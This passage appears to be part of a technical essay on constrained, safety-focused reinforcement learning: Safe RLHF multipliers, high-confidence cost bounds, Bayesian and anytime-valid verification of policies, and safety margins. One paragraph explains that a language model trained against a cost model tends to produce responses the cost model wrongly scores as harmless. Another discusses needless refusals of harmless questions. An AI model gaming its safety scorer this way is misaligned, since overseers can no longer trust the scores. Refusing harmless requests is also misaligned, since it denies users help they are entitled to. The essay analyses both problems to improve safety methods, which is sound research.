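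The multiplier follows a moving average of the cost model's scores, with no confidence margin. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that handle images as well as text, still works this way. Its printed update changes the logarithm of the multiplier in proportion to the multiplier. For small steps, a multiplier of 0.1 therefore changes a hundred times more slowly than a multiplier of 1. A small multiplier is slow to fall to zero, but also slow to rise again if the model becomes harmful again.

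Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. In the last two, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Human judges found 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The model's helpfulness rating rose by 364 points on the Elo scale, which is based on pairwise comparisons. On the usual version of the scale, the final model would win about 89% of helpfulness comparisons with the original.

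They also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier. In the third round, when the model was already fairly safe, training mostly improved helpfulness, as it should with a multiplier that falls once the limit is met.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, replaced the average cost with an upper bound:

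average cost + *K* × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

*K* shrinks as the batch and the set of test prompts grow, so the bound covers uncertainty about the average, not the worst responses. To enlarge the margin, the part of *K* for the training batch is multiplied by 4 and the part for the later safety test by 2. *K* is about 0.69 at 90% confidence, assuming a batch of 64 responses and 4,000 test prompts. If the cost scores had a standard deviation of 5, the model would need an average score 3.4 points below the limit. About 94% of this margin comes from the small training batch, so larger batches would reduce it considerably. The trained model must then pass a test on held-out prompts before release.

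The tighter constraint helped when the limit was strict. In one run at each of five cost limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, where lower is safer), Safe RLHF exceeded the limits of −9 and −12, while the high-confidence method met all five. In 30 further runs with a smaller model and a limit of 0, the high-confidence method never produced a model that broke the limit, although its specification allowed a 10% chance of this. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 30 successes in a row would be 4%.

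The new method did not seem less helpful. GPT-4 compared responses from the two methods, both trained on the same 3-billion-parameter model:

| Test | High-confidence method preferred | Tie | Safe RLHF preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Overall, safety-related prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |

The advantage in helpfulness is larger than chance would easily explain, while the advantage in harmlessness is borderline. A stricter limit can't raise the highest average reward a model could achieve, so the gain in helpfulness must come from something else, such as better optimisation or a difference between the reward model's scores and GPT-4's judgement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pessimism has no drawbacks.

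The confidence also applies only to the cost model's scores. A language model trained to get low scores will tend to produce responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless, which is the same selection problem. Testing on new prompts won't reveal this error if the same cost model scores the responses. In the last two rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models classified only about 85% of responses correctly.

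The meaning of the limit is uncertain too. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, so zero marks the boundary. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs only on comparisons. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change any comparison, so the comparisons alone don't determine which score separates harmful from harmless. Someone would have to calibrate the scores against human labels before we could infer much about harm from a statement such as "90% confident that the average cost is below zero".

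Neither study reports a rate of needless refusals in its main results, though this would be the most direct sign of over-satisfaction in a language model. A model that refuses a harmless medical question gets a low cost score but gives up helpfulness for no benefit. Helpfulness ratings partly reflect such refusals, but they also reflect style, accuracy and detail. A better comparison would tune both methods to the same rate of harmful responses and then count refusals on prompts that only look dangerous.

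Among newer methods, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates a response. The same paper describes two other successors to Safe RLHF. SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning stage with supervised learning, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which should make it harder to miss rare, severe harms when the average cost is low.

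### Why confidence made SNES less cautious

In all these methods, the margin adds caution because the pessimistic bound replaces an estimate that would otherwise hold the policy at the limit. In SNES, by contrast, the confidence calculation replaced a rule that was already far more cautious than the limit required. The table compares the options for a required rate of 85%, using the toy model with equal pulls from return and cost.

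| Rule | Measure of confidence | Predicted rate of safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Dual ascent on the observed rate | None | 85% |
| Dual ascent on a 98% lower bound from the last 1,000 episodes | Yes | Just over 87% |
| SNES, maximum likelihood | None | 92.5% |
| SNES, Bayesian, average over 60,000 episodes | Yes | 85.3% |

Adding a margin for uncertainty to dual ascent raises the satisfaction rate by about two percentage points. Switching from the maximum-likelihood rule to the Bayesian rule also adds such a margin, which raises the rate by about a third of a point, but the switch removes the 7.5 points that came from the maximum-likelihood rule's gentle slope.

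The margin for uncertainty is also unusually small in SNES because the learner estimates a single number, the overall satisfaction rate, from a record that grows to 60,000 episodes. A critic must estimate the cost of every action in every situation, including situations that a new policy has just begun to reach, so its uncertainty can remain large throughout training. The margin in SNES would be larger if the counts covered only recent policies.

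## Verifying the trained policy and the value of a safety margin

SNES uses its confidence during training to choose a weight, but a user can't judge from that number whether the finished policy is safe enough, because the counts behind it come from thousands of earlier policies, all run with added noise. To find out, someone has to freeze the policy, remove the noise and run new episodes.

The test episodes also have to be separate from any used to choose the policy. Suppose a developer tests 60 versions of a policy for 1,000 episodes each, and every version has a true satisfaction rate of 85%. On average, the best of the 60 results would be about 87.6% by luck alone, which would seem to justify 98% confidence that the true rate is above 85%. Testing the winner again on new episodes removes this bias.

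### How Bayesian verification works

Belzner and Wirsing verify a frozen policy with the same posterior that SNES uses in training. The test starts with both counts at zero. After each episode, it updates the counts and recalculates the confidence, *c_sat*. The policy passes as soon as *c_sat* reaches the required confidence, *c_req*, and fails as soon as *c_sat* falls to 1 − *c_req*, which is 0.02 when *c_req* is 0.98. Until then, the test keeps running episodes.

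With a required rate of 0.85, a policy needs at least 24 safe episodes to pass, but it can fail after two episodes. Because the flat prior starts the confidence at only 0.15, two violations in the first three episodes are enough to lower it to 0.012 or less and end the test. This happens to about 3% of policies with a true rate of 0.90 and about 5% of those with a true rate of 0.86, although both meet the requirement. Requiring a minimum number of episodes before the test can fail a policy would easily fix this.

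The method comes from statistical model checking, which estimates from simulations whether a system has a property with at least a given probability. *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems* (Jha, Clarke and colleagues, 2009) introduced a sequential Bayesian test for this. Earlier methods used a classical sequential test that compares two specific probabilities, so the user had to specify an "indifference region" around the threshold. The Bayesian test needs no such region, and Jha and colleagues proved that it eventually stops with probability one.

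Jha and colleagues stop testing when the Bayes factor is above a threshold *T* or below 1/*T*. The Bayes factor is the probability of the record if the system meets the requirement, divided by its probability if the system doesn't, with each probability averaged over the prior. Belzner and Wirsing's test, expressed in Bayes factors, has unequal thresholds. A policy needs a factor of about 278 to pass, because the evidence has to overcome a sceptical prior, but it fails at about 1/8.6.

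### How long a test takes

A policy that is only slightly safer than required needs a long test. For a policy with true rate *p*, an average record reaches 98% confidence after roughly

*n* ≈ 2.05² × 0.85 × 0.15 / (*p* − 0.85)²

episodes. This is the point where the expected surplus of safe episodes reaches 2.05 standard errors. Halving the distance to the limit makes the test four times as long.

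| True rate | Episodes for an average record to pass |
|---|---|
| 92.5% | 100 |
| 90% | 215 |
| 88% | 600 |
| 86% | 5,400 |
| 85.17% | 186,000 |

Individual tests can be much shorter or longer than this. Zuliani and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested their engine controller against a required probability of 0.9. A configuration with an estimated probability of 0.36 failed after 8 simulations, one at 0.98 passed after 44, and one at 0.85 took 710.

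The last row of the table is the rate that the toy model predicts for the current policy at the end of a Bayesian training run. Verifying such a policy would take about three times as many episodes as training it. A policy exactly at the limit is the hardest to verify, because its surplus doesn't grow steadily with more data. The maximum-likelihood learner, whose predicted rate is 92.5% in the toy model, would usually pass verification in about 100 episodes. Its excess safety therefore has some value that a comparison of returns omits.

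Belzner and Wirsing capped each periodic test at 1,000 episodes and ran 60 tests per run in Particle Dance and 20 in Obstacle Run. A policy needs a true rate of about 87.3% for an average record to pass within 1,000 episodes, so a policy at 86% would often reach the cap without a verdict. Belzner and Wirsing warn that SNES may still produce violating policies in Particle Dance, which is unsurprising because its target is so close to the limit. Verification results for the maximum-likelihood learner would have been a useful comparison, but the paper reports none.

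### What repeated checking does to the error rate

Belzner and Wirsing's specification requires the rates of false passes and false failures to be at most 1 − *c_req*, or 2%. A test run once, after a number of episodes fixed in advance, roughly meets the limit on false passes. With 1,000 episodes, for example, a policy would need 874 safe episodes to pass, and a policy whose true probability of a safe episode is just below 85% would pass about 2% of the time.

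Their test looks after every episode, however, and stops at the first success. A bad policy then has many chances to be briefly lucky. For a policy just below the limit, the first chance comes at episode 24, when the probability of an unbroken safe run is already 2%. Every later chance adds to that. An approximate calculation gives these probabilities of passing within 1,000 episodes:

| True rate | Probability of passing |
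|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 83% | 4% |
| 84% | 7% |
| Just below 85% | 14% |
| 86% (meets the requirement) | 30% |

The false-pass rate therefore exceeds 2% for policies between about 82% and the limit. Without the cap of 1,000 episodes, it would exceed a third for policies close enough to 85%.

Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. In forecast evaluation, *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) reports that it led common tests with a nominal error rate of 5% to wrongly reject the null hypothesis up to 15% of the time. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found the same mistake in most earlier work on checking decision processes with unknown probabilities. Those methods kept sampling until a confidence interval was narrow enough, which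 Kueffner and colleagues compare to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". The interval's guarantee held only for a sample size chosen in advance.

Testing many versions of a policy further increases the risk of a false pass. If a policy stayed at 84% throughout training and was tested 60 times independently, it would almost certainly pass at least once. Even if the false-pass rate really were 2%, the chance of at least one pass would be 70%. Belzner and Wirsing used their tests to track progress, not to pick a version, but a developer might be tempted to release the first version that passed.

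### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the posterior doesn't depend on why the test stopped. *Safe Testing* (2019) traces this result to Barnard in 1947. A record that justifies 98% confidence does so whether or not the developer planned to stop there.

This is correct on average over the prior. If the true rates of many policies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the flat prior assumes, at most 2% of the policies that passed would be inadequate, however often the developer checked the results. Zuliani and colleagues' error bound is also an average over the prior. For a Bayes factor of 278, it implies that at most 0.36% of all inadequate policies would pass. This is compatible with a 7% chance of passing at a true rate of 84%, because most inadequate policies under a flat prior have much lower rates and almost no chance of passing.

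Trained policies aren't spread evenly, though, because a learner that keeps its policy near the limit will mostly produce borderline ones. If half of the policies tested had a true rate of 84% and half had 86%, almost a fifth of those that passed would be inadequate.

De Heide and Grünwald (2017) show the same weakness in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, using simulations of wheat growing. They collected data until the odds in favour of one hypothesis reached 10 to 1, or until they had 25 observations. When they drew the effect size from the prior, the odds were accurate. When they fixed the effect size at one plausible value, the calculated odds were too high on average in tests that stopped early. With a fixed sample size, the error was much smaller. They conclude that only someone whose prior matches their real beliefs can fully rely on the Bayesian answer.

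A developer could use a more realistic prior, based on the measured rates of earlier policies from the same learner. This would help if those policies were similar to the new one. Such a prior would be harder to defend for the first policy in a new task, or after a change to the algorithm.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Another solution is a test whose bound on the error rate holds no matter when the test stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes such a test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the tester wants to reject. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, so a gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever reaching 50 dollars. Reaching 50 dollars is therefore evidence against the hypothesis at the 2% level, even if the gambler stops at that moment.

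For a safety test, the hypothesis to reject is that the true rate is exactly 0.85, the hardest inadequate case to rule out. The gambler's money after *s* safe episodes and *v* violations is

*M* = B(*s* + 1, *v* + 1) / (0.85ˢ × 0.15ᵛ)

The numerator is the probability of the sequence averaged over all rates with a flat prior, and the denominator is its probability at a rate of 0.85. The policy passes when *M* reaches 50 and the observed rate is above 0.85. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves the 2% limit when the true rate equals the rate in the denominator. The limit also holds for lower true rates, because a sequence with an observed rate above 0.85 is even less probable at a lower rate, and putting that rate in the denominator would make *M* larger.

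This rule needs only a small change to the Bayesian test. Under a flat prior, *M* is 1 divided by the posterior density at 0.85. Belzner and Wirsing's test passes a policy when the posterior probability of a value below 0.85 falls to 0.02, while the new rule passes it when the density at 0.85 falls to 0.02. The link between posterior density and a betting test is general, and *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses it to get intervals that are valid at every sample size, even if the prior is wrong.

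With the guarantee, the shortest pass takes 49 safe episodes instead of 24. An average record would need roughly three to four times as many episodes as before: about 270 at a true rate of 92.5%, 690 at 90%, 2,100 at 88% and 22,700 at 86%. Averaging only over rates above 85% in the numerator would save about a quarter of these episodes. With a cap of 1,000 episodes, an average record passes the basic version only if the true rate is at least about 89.2%, compared with 87.3% for the Bayesian test.

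In Kueffner and colleagues' benchmarks, the older method that handled repeated checks correctly needed about 50 times as many samples as the best method for each task. A Beta-based test with a flat prior, like the one above, needed only 1.5 times as many as the best method. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) compared tests that allow repeated checks with Bayesian tests, and found that the Bayesian tests stopped only slightly faster and had reliable coverage only with an appropriate prior.

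If test episodes are easy to run, testing once after a fixed number of them is simplest. With 1,000 episodes, a policy that is safe in 90% of episodes would almost always pass, and one that is safe in 88% would pass about three times in four. An anytime-valid test is more useful when episodes are hard to run and very safe policies should be able to finish testing early.

### Choosing a margin

A developer can add a safety margin by training for a higher rate than the specification requires, then testing against the original requirement. The main tradeoff is that a larger margin shortens the test, which the developer runs only once, but lowers the return in every episode of use.

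In the earlier example with three policies, moving from the balanced to the timid policy sacrificed 0.3 units of return per percentage point of safety. Suppose that this price applies to every point above 85%, and that a test episode costs as much as one unit of return. If the policy will run for *N* episodes, a margin of *m* percentage points costs

0.3 × *m* × *N* + 5,400 / *m*²

The first term is the lost return and the second is the length of the Bayesian test. The total is lowest when *m*³ = 36,000/*N*. The best margin is one point for a policy that will run for 36,000 episodes and two points for one that will run for 4,500. The toy model predicts a margin of 7.5 points for the maximum-likelihood rule, which would be best only for a policy that will run for about 85 episodes, fewer than the test itself would take.

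Simulated tests are usually quick. At Belzner and Wirsing's speed of less than a millisecond per step, 5,400 episodes of Particle Dance would take at most four and a half minutes on a laptop, and 186,000 would take about two and a half hours. Raising the cap on test episodes would then make more sense than giving up return. On a physical robot, if each episode took five minutes, including the reset, 215 episodes would take 18 hours and 5,400 would take almost 19 days.

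Variation between training runs is another reason for a margin. Suppose the final satisfaction rates of different runs are spread around the training target with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A target of 85% would then produce an inadequate policy in half of the runs, and a target of 87% in about 9%. Training several policies and testing each one could be preferable to a large margin, but the developer would need a stricter test because each additional policy is another chance for a false pass. With five candidates, a false-pass rate of 0.4% for each keeps the overall rate at 2%.

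Conditions can also change after the test. Belzner and Wirsing note that verification holds only if the policy meets the same distribution of situations in use as in the test. For example, a policy might be safe in 88% of episodes under test conditions but only 75% in crowded rooms. If the test included no crowded rooms but a fifth of the episodes in use took place in them, the overall rate would fall to 85.4%. A three-point margin would be just enough to cover this drop of 2.6 points.

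Estimating such a change is better than guessing. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* reweights its data when patients at a new hospital are older than those at the original one. It also sets its internal target slightly below the permitted violation rate, to allow for a known chance that one of its estimates is wrong. That margin has a stated cause and size, so a user can check whether it is still necessary.

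No fixed margin covers every change, so a policy may also need monitoring in use. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses betting tests to detect when an environment no longer matches the model behind a safety guarantee. The monitor limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the system runs. In one example, an agent's moves should succeed 65–85% of the time, but wind raises the rate to 95% in one direction and lowers it to 55% in the other. If the agent moves equally often both ways, the overall rate is 75%, which is within the expected range, so a monitor must account for direction to detect the wind.

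These are good reasons for a margin, but they don't justify letting the maximum-likelihood rule set its size. That margin depends on how strongly return and cost influence the policy, not on the price of testing or the conditions of use. The developer would not know the margin before training, and a change to the reward could alter it. A developer who wants a margin of three points can set the training target to 88%, use a rule that keeps the policy close to that target, and test the policy against 85%.
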